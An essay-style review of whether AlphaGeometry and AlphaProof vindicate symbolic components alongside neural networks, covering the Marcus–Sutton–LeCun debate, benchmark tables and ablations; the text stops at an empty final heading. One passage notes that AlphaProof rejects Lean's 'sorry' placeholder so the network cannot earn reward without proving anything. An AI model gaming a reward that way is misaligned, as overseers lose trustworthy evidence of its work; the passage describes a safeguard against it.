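# Do hybrid systems like AlphaGeometry vindicate symbolic components alongside neural networks?

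## What the dispute is about and what would count as vindication

AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof are programs from Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, that prove theorems as hard as those in the leading mathematics contest for school students. Both are hybrid (or neurosymbolic) systems. Each combines a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training, with symbolic software, which follows rules that people wrote. For most of the history of AI, these were rival approaches. When the two programs succeeded, long-time advocates of symbolic methods said this proved them right, while researchers from the neural network tradition credited the success to learning and computing power.

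### Symbols, networks and search

Symbolic AI treats thinking as a kind of algebra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, probably its best-known defender today, gives an example in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 essay in Nautilus. If x = y + 2 and y = 12, a program substitutes 12 for y and gets x = 14. This works for any value of y, including values nobody has tried, because it doesn't depend on resemblance to earlier cases. Facts about the world can be put in the same form, up to a point. Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984, holds more than 25 million axioms. Given the rules that daughters are children, that parents love their children and that people smile when they see someone they love, its software can conclude that you would smile on seeing your daughter. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) gives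 this example and notes that the rule about parents has exceptions, since some don't love their children.

A neural network contains no such statements. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every signal from the layer below by an adjustable number, called a weight, and adds up the results. Training changes the weights until the outputs are right. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, explains the process in an interview for Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of conversations with AI researchers. One could nudge a single weight, test the network, keep the change if it helped, and repeat. That works but is very slow. The standard method, backpropagation, calculates for all the weights at once whether a slightly larger or smaller value would reduce the error. An early task that excited Hinton involved a family tree. Given the inputs "Charlotte"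 and "mother", the network had to produce "Victoria". A symbolic program would apply rules of kinship, whereas the network learned a set of numerical features for each person and produced the answer through the interactions between those features.

In search, a program tries possible steps, then possible steps after those, until some sequence reaches the goal. The difficulty is the number of branches. For example, the tree of moves in the board game Go contains about 10^170 positions. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go grandmaster, used learned search, in which a trained network picks out promising moves and the program searches only among those.

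The Program-Aided Language model, or PAL, is a small hybrid system. Its language model, a neural network trained to predict text, turns a question in ordinary words into Python code. Conventional software runs the code, and the language model puts the result back into words.

Much of the argument is about olympiad problems. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for teams of secondary-school students. Contestants get six problems, three on each of two days, and judges mark each solution out of seven, for a maximum of 42 points. About half the contestants win a medal, and the cut-offs for bronze, silver and gold change each year with the results. Contestants have to write proofs, so a lucky guess earns almost nothing. Software can also check proofs if somebody first translates the problem into a formal language.

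### The positions

Marcus claimed vindication in July 2024, the week Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and an updated AlphaGeometry had together reached the silver-medal standard. Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, argues that language models predict the next word and have no inherent means of checking whether the prediction is true, so one can either abandon them or use them as components of larger systems that reason better. He sees the two DeepMind programs as examples of the second option, which show that networks and symbol systems "can be profitably combined". He also makes the much stronger claim that "there can be no path to AGI without neurosymbolic AI." AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can reason and carry its knowledge to new situations as well as people can.

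Marcus concedes that people had to translate the olympiad problems for the machines, which he calls "a kind of cheat". The case against plain language models has held up less well. It relied on chatbots of the time failing altered versions of familiar riddles, and it included a forecast that the generative AI bubble would begin to burst within twelve months, which didn't happen.

Marcus restated the case with the computer scientist Vaishak Belle in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026), written for a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They are more careful there about general AI, calling the hybrid approach "likely necessary" but not sufficient. They are firmer about logic. Sound reasoning has to hold when variables are renamed, and it has to respect properties such as transitivity (if A exceeds B and B exceeds C, then A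 exceeds C). Since language models stumble over slight variations of familiar problems, Belle and Marcus consider a separate logical solver "unavoidable". But they define hybrid systems broadly, including language models that call a code interpreter and even AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, because its designers built geometric constraints into it. The definition is so broad that it's easy to find successful hybrids and hard to imagine what would count as a failure of the approach.

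The standard citation for the opposing view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a blog post of about a thousand words by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success). It describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. The breakthrough comes from others who scale up two general methods, search and learning, as computing power gets cheaper. Sutton allows that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks that in practice they compete for researchers' time, and that the knowledge makes programs too complicated to benefit from more computing. He still held this view in 2025, when he told *Nature* that "adding a symbolic, more manually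 crafted element is probably a mistake."

Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) presents AlphaProof as a success and an early example of machines that learn from their own experience. AlphaProof began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. David Silver also co-wrote the AlphaProof paper, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which treats the proof language Lean as the environment in which an agent learns. Marcus and Sutton therefore both claim AlphaProof as support for their views, and neither has the facts wrong. They disagree about the role of the formal proving system, which Marcus counts as half of AlphaProof and Sutton counts as the environment it learns in.

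Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has a more technical objection to neurosymbolic approaches. Marcus quotes a post on X in which LeCun was "very skeptical" of them, and LeCun gives a longer argument in the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, a clip from when Meta was still Facebook. Backpropagation needs a small change in a weight to cause a small change in the error, because it uses the slope of the error (the gradient) to decide which way to adjust the weight. A logical rule either applies or it doesn't, so there is no slope to use. LeCun's remedy, which he credits to Hinton, is to replace symbols with vectors (lists of numbers) and logic with continuous functions. He also thinks that getting experts to write down what they know is impractical on a large scale.

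LeCun may have changed his position since. In 2026 he joined a company that works on reasoning and on world models, which predict the consequences of actions, and Marcus declared the reversal complete in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*. That seems premature, because LeCun was already recommending a form of reasoning in the podcast clip that doesn't require hand-written logic. In it, a system searches for the plan with the lowest "energy", a score that is higher for worse plans.

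Hinton's comparison with engines has several versions. In Marcus's 2024 retelling, hybrids are like petrol engines stuck needlessly onto electric ones. According to the Nautilus essay, Hinton told European Union leaders that more money for symbolic approaches would be "a huge mistake", like investing in combustion engines in the era of electric cars. Hinton's remarks to Ford are more specific. He imagined car makers who admit that electric motors are good and then use one to inject petrol into the engine. He said that people in conventional AI want deep learning as "a kind of low-level servant" for their symbolic reasoning.

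It matters which component serves the other. In AlphaGeometry the network suggests additions to a diagram and a symbolic engine does the deducing, which is close to the car Hinton was making fun of. In AlphaProof the symbolic component serves the network, which learns from the results of Lean's proof checks. Hinton's view didn't depend on networks already being able to reason. He told Ford it would be "quite a long time" before they reasoned as well as people. In a later interview with Mounk, he justified his view by saying that perception and intuition should be solved first, as evolution did in animals, and that reasoning comes next.

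### Four things that "vindicate" can mean

Some of this is real disagreement and some of it comes from one word covering several claims:

1. A hybrid system does better than either of its parts alone.
2. The symbolic part is necessary for the result.
3. Hand-written knowledge does the main work and keeps paying off as systems grow.
4. General AI requires symbolic components, meaning software that manipulates explicit statements or code by fixed rules that people wrote.

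Marcus asserts that hybrids do better than their parts, and his opponents have little reason to deny it. Sutton's account implies the same, at least for a while, because he grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term". Hinton compares hybrids to a car that uses an electric motor to inject petrol into its engine, and such a car would presumably run.

Necessity is harder to establish. An ablation, a test that removes or replaces one part of a system, can show that AlphaGeometry as DeepMind built it fails without its deduction engine, but not that every other design would fail without one. To judge that, one has to see whether anyone later reached the same result another way. Belle and Marcus claim that symbolic components are necessary for reliable logical reasoning in general. LeCun and Hinton expect neural networks to achieve it without a hand-built logic module. If Sutton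 is right, a component that is necessary this year may contribute nothing in ten.

Sutton mainly objects to the idea that hand-written knowledge accounts for most of a system's performance and will continue to. Marcus defends that idea less than one would expect. He does argue in the Nautilus essay that much of the world's knowledge exists mainly in symbolic form and that relearning all of it from scratch would be foolhardy. But he praises the DeepMind systems for combining neural and symbolic components, and a combination can work very well even if nearly all of its improvement comes from the neural half. On this reading, both men could be right about AlphaGeometry.

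They also classify search differently. Marcus lists AlphaGo's tree search as the symbolic half of a hybrid. Sutton lists search and learning as the two methods that scale with computing power, and his first example is the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which relied mostly on search and did very little learning. Any system in which a network guides a search will therefore count as evidence for both sides.

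Lean raises a similar problem. Its rules determine which steps in a proof are valid, much as the rules of chess determine which moves are legal, and people don't regard a chess program as relying on human expertise just because its programmers entered the legal moves. Sutton objects to built-in advice about how to play. A geometry engine looks closer to advice because people chose its particular rules of deduction, though exactly where to draw the line is debatable.

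The claim about general AI is the boldest of the four, and olympiad results support it least, because showing that one design works does not rule out the others. If a network matched these results with no symbolic software around it, they would no longer be a reason to think such software indispensable. In a 2022 article in the magazine Noema, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning accepted that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols. They questioned whether designers have to install that ability as a ready-made module or whether a network can learn it.

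### What the symbolic part is there to do

The term "symbolic component" covers software that does quite different things. It can derive new facts from old ones, as AlphaGeometry's engine does. It can check what a network proposes, as Lean does. It can generate training data, and Marcus points out that symbolic systems did this for both AlphaProof and the updated AlphaGeometry. It can also calculate, as the Python interpreter does in PAL.

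A component that reasons has to contain much of what people know about the subject, while a checker needs only the rules of valid inference and can serve every branch of mathematics. Tests that remove the symbolic program are harder to interpret when it produced the training data, because its work survives in the network's weights after it is switched off. It isn't settled whether calculation belongs on the list. Belle and Marcus ask in a footnote whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a dedicated logic solver, and they leave the question open.

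d’Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, draws a stricter boundary. Artur d'Avila Garcez, who has worked on such systems for two decades, doesn't count a language model as neurosymbolic merely because symbols go in and come out. Once something executes the code that the model writes, he does. He also separates two ways of joining the traditions. In neurosymbolic integration, researchers put logic into the network itself, through its architecture or through the error score that training minimises, and extract rules from it afterwards. His example is a network that learns from pictures which of two towers of blocks is taller. If researchers can extract from it the general rule that "greater than" is transitive, the rule holds for towers of any height, including heights that never appeared in training. In a hybrid system, by contrast, two separate parts pass results back and forth, and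 his examples include a language model whose output goes to a proof assistant.

AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof are couplings of this second sort, so LeCun's objection is much weaker against them. No gradient has to pass through the deduction engine or Lean. The symbolic software generates examples or checks validity, and training adjusts only the network. His objection still applies to integration, which d'Avila Garcez and many others in the field are trying to build, but the success of these two programs isn't evidence for integration.

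### Three questions for each system

An account of what fails without the symbolic part has to specify which of its functions are lost and whether anything else could have performed them.

What fails without the learned part gets less attention than it should. If a symbolic engine did nearly as well by itself, that would support the case for hand-written rules but somewhat weaken the case for combining them with a neural network.

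The test of the bitter lesson is which part improved when the system was scaled up. If a second version does better because people wrote better rules for it, that counts against Sutton's view. If it does better because of a larger network, more training data or a longer search, with the rules unchanged, Marcus can still claim that hybrids work, but the result counts against the idea that hand-written knowledge drives the progress. A faster engine is harder to classify, because running old rules on more hardware still uses human knowledge, but also relies on the growth in computing power that Sutton emphasized.

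## AlphaGeometry: a language model paired with a geometry deduction engine

AlphaGeometry alternates between its deduction engine and a small neural language model until the engine derives the conclusion or the search reaches its maximum number of rounds.

### The loop

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with the theorem that if sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, so are the angles at B and C. In this illustration, the deduction engine first derives what it can from AB = AC, but runs out of new facts before it reaches the angles. The language model then takes the problem as input and outputs one line defining D as the midpoint of BC. This gives the engine two more facts, that BD = DC and that B, D and C lie on one line. Triangles ABD and ACD also share AD, so all three pairs of sides are equal, the triangles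 are congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

The point D is an auxiliary construction, meaning that the proof needs it but the theorem doesn't mention it. The engine can't add D itself, because its rules only yield facts about points already in the diagram, and there is no limit to the points one could add. If the midpoint hadn't helped, the model would have proposed another construction, and so on for up to 16 rounds. The program also follows many alternatives at once using beam search, which keeps only the 512 sequences of constructions with the highest scores from the model.

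The engine itself has two halves. The first holds rules of the form "if these statements are true, then so is that one". It looks for points that fit the "if" part and adds the conclusion to its list of facts. The second half does algebra, because olympiad proofs often involve long chains of adding and subtracting angles, which the rules don't cover. It gives each line a variable for its direction, so that a statement about two equal angles becomes an equation such as a − b = c − d. Equal ratios of lengths take the same form once one replaces each length by its logarithm. The engine then solves all the equations together by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for systems of linear equations. Suppose it has these two:

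a − b = b − c

d − c = a − d

The first equation rearranges to a + c = 2b and the second to a + c = 2d, so b = d. If b and d are the directions of two lines, those lines are parallel, and the first half of the engine can apply its rules to that fact. The halves take turns until neither finds anything new, usually after a few seconds to a few minutes.

### Where the training data came from

Very few geometry proofs exist in machine-readable form, so the team used the engine to generate some. They created nearly a billion random sets of premises and had the engine derive everything it could from each. For every fact the engine derived, a traceback procedure identified the premises and steps the proof needed. The team ran this process for 72 hours on 100,000 processors and, after removing duplicates, had 100 million theorems with proofs.

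The traceback also produced examples of auxiliary constructions. In one random diagram, the engine derived that the line HA is perpendicular to BC. The proof used two other points, D and E, although HA and BC can be drawn without them. The program therefore moved D and E from the premises into the proof, as constructions a solver would have to think of. About 9 million of the proofs contain at least one such construction. The team trained the network from scratch on all 100 million proofs, then trained it further on those 9 million.

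Everything the network learned about geometry therefore came from the engine. Human knowledge also entered through the set of constructions people chose for the random diagrams. The set includes ready-made constructions such as the centroid of a triangle, and Trinh and colleagues think this is why the engine rediscovered some fairly complex known theorems.

### The 2024 tests

The team tested the system on IMO-AG-30, a set of 30 geometry problems from olympiads since 2000. The set contains the eligible problems that their geometry language could express, about three quarters of the total. They compared the system with GPT-4, OpenAI's general language model at the time. The human-written heuristics are rules of thumb about which points to add.

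| System | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Engine, geometric rules only | 7 |
| Engine, rules and algebra | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with human-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without pretraining on all the engine's proofs | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without the second round of training | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

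On these numbers, the hybrid is far better than its engine alone. A general language model was a poor substitute for the specialised one, since GPT-4's suggestions helped the engine solve only one more problem. Without pretraining, the hybrid's score dropped from 25 to 21, even though the pretraining data consisted mostly of pure deduction, with no constructions. Pretraining probably made the network better at proposing constructions because a construction is only useful if this particular engine can do something with it.

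The table doesn't show how AlphaGeometry's own network performs without the engine, which matters here. GPT-4's score of zero is not a substitute, because nobody had trained GPT-4 on these proofs. AlphaGeometry's advantage over the engine with heuristics also depends on problem difficulty. On a set of 231 mostly easier problems, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the engine with heuristics solved 92.2%.

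### Solving the problems without a network

The 2024 results made hand-written methods look rather weak. The best earlier method in the comparison was Wu's method, which Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978. It turns the premises and the conclusion into polynomial equations in the coordinates of the points, then uses algebra to check whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues allowed an existing implementation up to 48 hours per problem and reported that it solved ten.

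Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*. Wu's method solved 15 problems, even though the researchers couldn't enter four of the 30 into their software. On a laptop, it solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each. Running it alongside AlphaGeometry's engine, and accepting whichever finished first, solved 21 problems with no neural network. Doing the same with the full AlphaGeometry solved 27, because Wu's method solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had not. An average gold medallist would solve 25.9. However, Wu's method gives no proof that a person could follow, and it tends to run out of memory on hard problems.

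The purely symbolic score of 21 is still below AlphaGeometry's 25. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) closed the gap with HAGeo, a program that has a deduction engine much like AlphaGeometry's but no neural network. When the engine gets stuck, HAGeo computes the coordinates of the diagram and looks for points with unusual properties, such as a point where three lines meet or a midpoint of two points that lies on a circle. It picks at random among these candidates, adds points in up to six rounds, and runs the engine again, starting over if that fails. With 4,096 attempts per problem, it solved 28 of the 30.

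More surprisingly, they still solved 25 problems in a control experiment that replaced the heuristics with random constructions. Their engine alone solves 15, so the random constructions added ten solutions, almost as many as the eleven that AlphaGeometry's trained network added to its own engine.

Ten may be the right number for AlphaGeometry as well, because Duan and colleagues found that one of its 25 published proofs is wrong. The ninth step of its solution to the first problem of the 2020 olympiad assumes, without proof, that three points lie on a line. They suspect a programming error. A symbolic engine guarantees correct proofs only if its code is correct.

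This doesn't show that the network was useless, because HAGeo also has a better engine. It is 20 to 24 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, averaging 1.75 seconds per problem on the same machine where the older one averaged 42.77. It can also handle two names for the same point, which AlphaGeometry's engine can't. A system with an engine that fast has time to test many bad guesses. Duan and colleagues didn't run the obvious experiment of giving AlphaGeometry's network the faster engine.

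The same problem affects their larger benchmark, HAGeo-409, whose 409 problems are harder on average than those in IMO-AG-30. AlphaGeometry solved 177 of them, random points 204 and HAGeo's heuristics 263, the last two with 2,048 attempts per problem. But the team cut AlphaGeometry's beam from 512 sequences to 16 and its depth from 16 rounds to eight so that it could run on a 64-core machine within an hour and a half. This must have lowered its score, though perhaps not by much, as the original system still solved 21 of the 30 olympiad problems with a beam of only eight.

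The comparison between random points and heuristics is cleaner, because both used the same engine and the same number of attempts. The human-designed heuristics clearly helped. Random construction solved 218 with four times as many attempts, still well short of the 263 that the heuristics solved with the smaller number. The heuristics also improved with more attempts, reaching 287.

So on IMO-AG-30, removing the learned part does not reduce the number of problems solved, provided the engine is fast enough. This result is stronger evidence for hand-written rules than for hybrids, but it may not hold for harder problems. *GenesisGeo* (2025) objects to purely symbolic search in general because it can become inefficient as added points multiply the possibilities, and HAGeo solved only nine of the 65 problems in the two hardest bands of its own benchmark.

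### What improved in AlphaGeometry2

The best evidence for the network comes from AlphaGeometry2, which was also part of the system that reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 olympiad. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested it on all the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, divided into 50 test problems. It solved 42, including all of IMO-AG-30. Its engine alone solved 16, and the original AlphaGeometry solved 27.

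Some of its solutions look very hard to find by guessing. For a problem from the 2009 shortlist (problems that experts proposed for the olympiad), it added thirteen points, most of them centres of circles through three other points. The team knew of no earlier solution that avoided both heavy computation and proof by contradiction. HAGeo, which adds points in at most six rounds, could not have found that proof, though it might have found another.

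The team improved both sides of the system at once, which makes it hard to say what the gain came from, but part of it came from work done by hand. People extended the geometry language to cover moving points, linear equations between angles or lengths, and questions that ask for a value. This raised the share of olympiad problems the language can express from 66% (33 of 50) to 88% (44). Since AlphaGeometry2 solved 42, at least nine of its solutions depended on the extension. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a later hybrid, Seed-Geometry, whose designers also extended its language by hand, adding single commands for constructions that would otherwise take many ruler-and-compass steps.

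The rules of deduction hardly changed. The team tried to keep the engine's logical strength about the same, apart from letting it handle two names for one point, and without a network the new engine solves only two more of the 50 problems than the old one. But it is over 300 times faster, with the average run on a set of hard problems falling from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4. The speedup allows more search and more training data in the same time without adding any knowledge of geometry. Sutton expects this kind of gain to last, although here it came from programmers who redesigned the algorithm around triangles and circles.

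The training set grew to about 300 million theorems, half of them with auxiliary constructions. The new language models build on Google's Gemini and have up to 3.3 billion adjustable weights, up from 151 million. The largest model solved about as many olympiad problems as smaller ones, but broadening the search helped much more. When the team used only the model's most likely suggestion at each step, the system solved two of the 26 problems that needed constructions. Taking 32 varied samples raised that to nine. A full beam search solved 38 of all 50 problems, and running several models and search strategies in parallel, with a shared store of proved facts, raised the total to 42.

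This partly supports Sutton's thesis. Better deduction rules explain little of the improvement and search explains a lot, but the system could have solved at most 33 problems if nobody had extended the language. The remaining failures fit his account better. Two of the problems that AlphaGeometry2 attempted and failed call for techniques such as inversion (a transformation that can turn circles into lines), which nobody had coded into the engine. In theory it could solve them without these techniques, but the proofs would be longer and need more added points. Six other problems involve inequalities or a variable number of points, which the language can't express. Chervonyi and colleagues print several pages of rules that the engine would need for inequalities, but say they left them out of the system. A network can't make up for missing rules by proposing more points, so somebody has to write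 them.

The original AlphaGeometry also relied on people to translate each problem into its language, a step that Marcus called a kind of cheat. For AlphaGeometry2, the team gave Gemini a few dozen worked examples, asked it for five translations of each problem, and had it combine them into one. This worked for 33 of the 44 problems that the language can express. At the 2025 olympiad, the automated system solved the geometry problem from its ordinary wording in 20 seconds. But *NL2AGBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of translation, still describes translation as a key bottleneck.

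More training data may matter less than the growth to 300 million theorems suggests. *Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on 100,000 generated problems and solved 22 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, while AlphaGeometry needed 20 million to solve 21. This comparison somewhat overstates the newer system's advantage, because it started from a language model with seven billion weights that had already learned mathematics from other data, whereas AlphaGeometry's network was trained from scratch. The newer system also had a slightly stronger engine, which solves 16 problems alone. The special training still clearly contributed, because the same engine solved only 17 problems when paired with a general model, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

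### Proofs without the engine

All of these systems keep some symbolic software, so they don't show what a network could do by itself. Chatbots did poorly at first. Chervonyi and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 and an early reasoning version of Gemini solved none of the 50 problems.

AlphaGeometry2's own models are a fairer test because their training data contained whole proofs, so they can write deductions as well as constructions. The team sampled 32 attempts at a full proof for each olympiad problem and used the engine to check every step separately. The models made few syntax errors and most of their steps were valid, counting some that the team judged correct but the engine couldn't confirm. Small models did about as well as large ones, but no attempt produced a complete proof. Chervonyi and colleagues still see support for the idea that language models "can be self-sufficient without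 depending on external tools", though they consider the tools essential until models run faster and stop hallucinating.

A proof can fail even when most of its steps are valid. If each step independently had a 95% chance of being right, a 50-step proof would be entirely right about one time in thirteen. The engine removes that problem because its deductions don't become less reliable as the proof gets longer. The models had also learned to write their steps from the engine's own proofs.

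AlphaGeometry therefore needs its engine, which does the deduction and checking and supplies the training data. Wu's method can decide about half of the problems in IMO-AG-30 instead, but it is also a symbolic program. The language models that solved olympiad problems in ordinary language in 2025 are better evidence on whether a network could do all of this work.

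## AlphaProof: reinforcement learning inside the Lean proof checker

AlphaProof divides the work differently from AlphaGeometry. Its network proposes every step of a proof, and the symbolic software, Lean, carries out and checks each one. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant for mathematics in general.

### A proof in Lean

At every point in a Lean proof there is a proof state, which lists what one may assume (the hypotheses) and what is left to prove (the goals). People change the state with tactics, small programs that each carry out some reasoning. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of proving that, for any statements P and Q, "P and Q" implies "Q and P". In Lean's notation this is ∀ P Q, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P, and two tactics are enough:

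```
intro P Q h
simp [h]
```

The first tactic takes any two statements P and Q and assumes "P and Q" under the name h. The state now contains h as a hypothesis and "Q and P" as the goal. The second tactic simplifies the goal using h, and nothing is left to prove.

Meanwhile, the tactics have built a proof term, a piece of code that contains the whole argument. Here it amounts to a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel, the part of Lean that everything else depends on, checks the finished term. If a buggy tactic builds a faulty term, the kernel rejects it.

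Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", which closes any goal so that people can leave gaps while they work. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) uses it to "prove" that 2 = 2. AlphaProof's software has to reject any step that contains "sorry", because a network rewarded for finishing proofs could otherwise earn the reward without proving anything.

Few people build proofs from nothing. They use Mathlib, a large library of definitions, theorems and tactics that mathematicians have written for Lean.

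### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof's network has three billion adjustable weights. It reads the proof state as text, suggests tactics to try, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. DeepMind first trained it to predict text, using about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of code and mathematics with all Lean code removed. DeepMind then trained it to imitate human-written proofs, using about 300,000 steps from Mathlib, each of which pairs a proof state with the tactic its author chose.

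The next stage was trial and error, which required a huge supply of problems. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that inspired AlphaProof, learned chess by playing games from the usual starting position. Mathematics has no equivalent starting point, and people had written relatively few problems in Lean. The team therefore trained a version of Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, starting from about 2,500 expert translations. The model turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements, including many versions of the same problem. The translation took around 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), and the trial and error took 80,000.

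Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 representative olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right at the first attempt. The network could practise even on a mistranslated problem, because it was still a mathematical statement. For each statement, the training software chose at random whether the network should try to prove or disprove it. Every tactic lost the network a point, which favoured short proofs. Only proofs and disproofs that passed Lean's checks went back into the training data, where they made up 90% of the examples. The other 10% still came from Mathlib.

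### Search and practice on variants

AlphaProof explores a tree of proof states. At each new state, it samples several tactics from the network, runs them in Lean, discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same place. It then decides where to look next by giving each tactic a score, which in simplified form is:

closeness to a proof + c × network's probability for the tactic × √(visits to all tactics here) / (visits to this tactic + 1)

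Closeness is 1 when the estimated number of remaining steps is one, and shrinks by a constant factor for each additional step. The rest of the formula, weighted by c, favours tactics that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. Some tactics split a goal into several. For example, proving "P and Q" requires proving both P and Q. The program then focuses on the goal it rates as hardest, because the whole proof fails if that one does.

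For problems this search doesn't solve, DeepMind added a second round of trial and error that focuses on one problem at a time. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and further rounds of rewriting bring the total to hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network trains on these variants while it keeps attempting the original. The mathematician George Pólya similarly advised students to try an easier related problem first.

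The team tested AlphaProof on 258 past IMO problems, leaving out geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates.

| Average computing per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

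More computing kept helping, but the gains required far more of it. On the IMO problems, 360 times as much search raised the share solved by about ten percentage points. Going from the second row to the last took 1,000 times as much computing and added about another fifteen points. Even then, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, compared with over 70% in algebra and number theory.

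Training also made the search much more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of the IMO problems with 300 simulations (single rounds of search). Earlier versions solved fewer even with far more simulations. This comparison is the closest the paper comes to an ablation of the learned part, and it suggests that search can't make up for a weaker network.

A version of AlphaProof with no network would probably do very badly. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, describe how most purely symbolic provers ran into a combinatorial explosion, as the number of possible paths grew exponentially with the length of the proof. Random guesses worked surprisingly well in olympiad geometry, but there a fast engine did all the deduction between guesses, whereas in Lean the guesses have to include the deductions.

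### The 2024 olympiad

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6, and AlphaGeometry2 solved problem 4, the geometry problem. Only five contestants solved problem 6, the hardest. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 out of 42 points, one short of gold. Contestants have two sessions of 4.5 hours, whereas AlphaProof needed up to three days for a single problem, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

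The three problems that AlphaProof solved required an answer as well as a proof. Gemini, with access to Python, generated 500 possible answers to each problem, and AlphaProof tried to disprove each answer for up to ten minutes. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, which Marcus called a kind of cheat. DeepMind had consulted the judges, who cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems. The team also pointed out that contestants can get the problems in their own language. That comparison is a bit generous, because translating into Lean means spelling out everything a human reader would take for granted. The experts' first day of attempts to translate problem 5 failed.

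Still, the criticism matters less than it seemed, because in a side experiment DeepMind's automatic translator succeeded on problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve. It's also a slightly awkward criticism for an advocate of hybrids to make, since the problems needed translating only because part of the system was symbolic, and the component that could translate them was a neural network.

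### Rules of chess or expert advice?

The AlphaProof paper supports Silver and Sutton's reading, since it credits "learning at scale from grounded experience". The results fit this description, because DeepMind increased the training, search and number of practice problems while the logic that the kernel enforces stayed the same. But AlphaProof relied more on human work than AlphaZero did, as it began by imitating human proofs and practised on problems that people had originally written.

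But all of that learning depended on Lean. If the network had trained on proofs that merely looked convincing, it could have learned to produce more of them. According to the paper, checking reasoning in ordinary language was still an active research problem, and researchers relied on known answers or on systems that nobody could fully trust. A better checker of ordinary-language proofs might have replaced Lean, but DeepMind didn't have one.

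Lean also supplied some of the reasoning. Its tactic linarith proves statements that follow from linear equations and inequalities, and AlphaProof used it so often that the team compiled it to faster code. Lean's website gives an example for a similar tactic, grind. If x and y are whole numbers, 11x + 13y is between 27 and 45, and 7x − 9y is at least −10, grind proves in one step that 7x − 9y is greater than 4. A network that can call such a tactic doesn't have to learn that kind of algebra. DeepMind also added about 100 elementary theorems and some tactics, many of which are now in Mathlib.

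AlphaProof couldn't work on problems whose underlying concepts people hadn't yet defined in Lean. Mathlib lacked some of the concepts that olympiad geometry needs, such as incircles, which made many of the problems impractical even to state, so AlphaGeometry2 had to handle problem 4. DeepMind's announcement thanked the contributors to Lean and Mathlib, "without whom AlphaProof wouldn't have been possible."

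The comparison with the rules of chess works for the kernel, which gives no advice on how to find a proof. It works much less well for Mathlib, whose theorems and tactics are human expertise, like a book of chess openings, although the network has to learn when to use them. Definitions are harder to classify. They give no advice either, but somebody has to choose them and get them right before the network can start looking for proofs.

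The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes treats deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman draws on her account to argue that Lean mechanises the sceptic. That describes the kernel well but leaves out linarith, which does some of the prover's work.

A useful ablation would remove linarith and similar tactics but keep the kernel. If AlphaProof regained its performance with more training, Sutton's reading would look much stronger. If it didn't, the expertise in Mathlib would explain more of AlphaProof's success than the comparison with AlphaZero suggests.

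### Finding proofs and checking them in 2026

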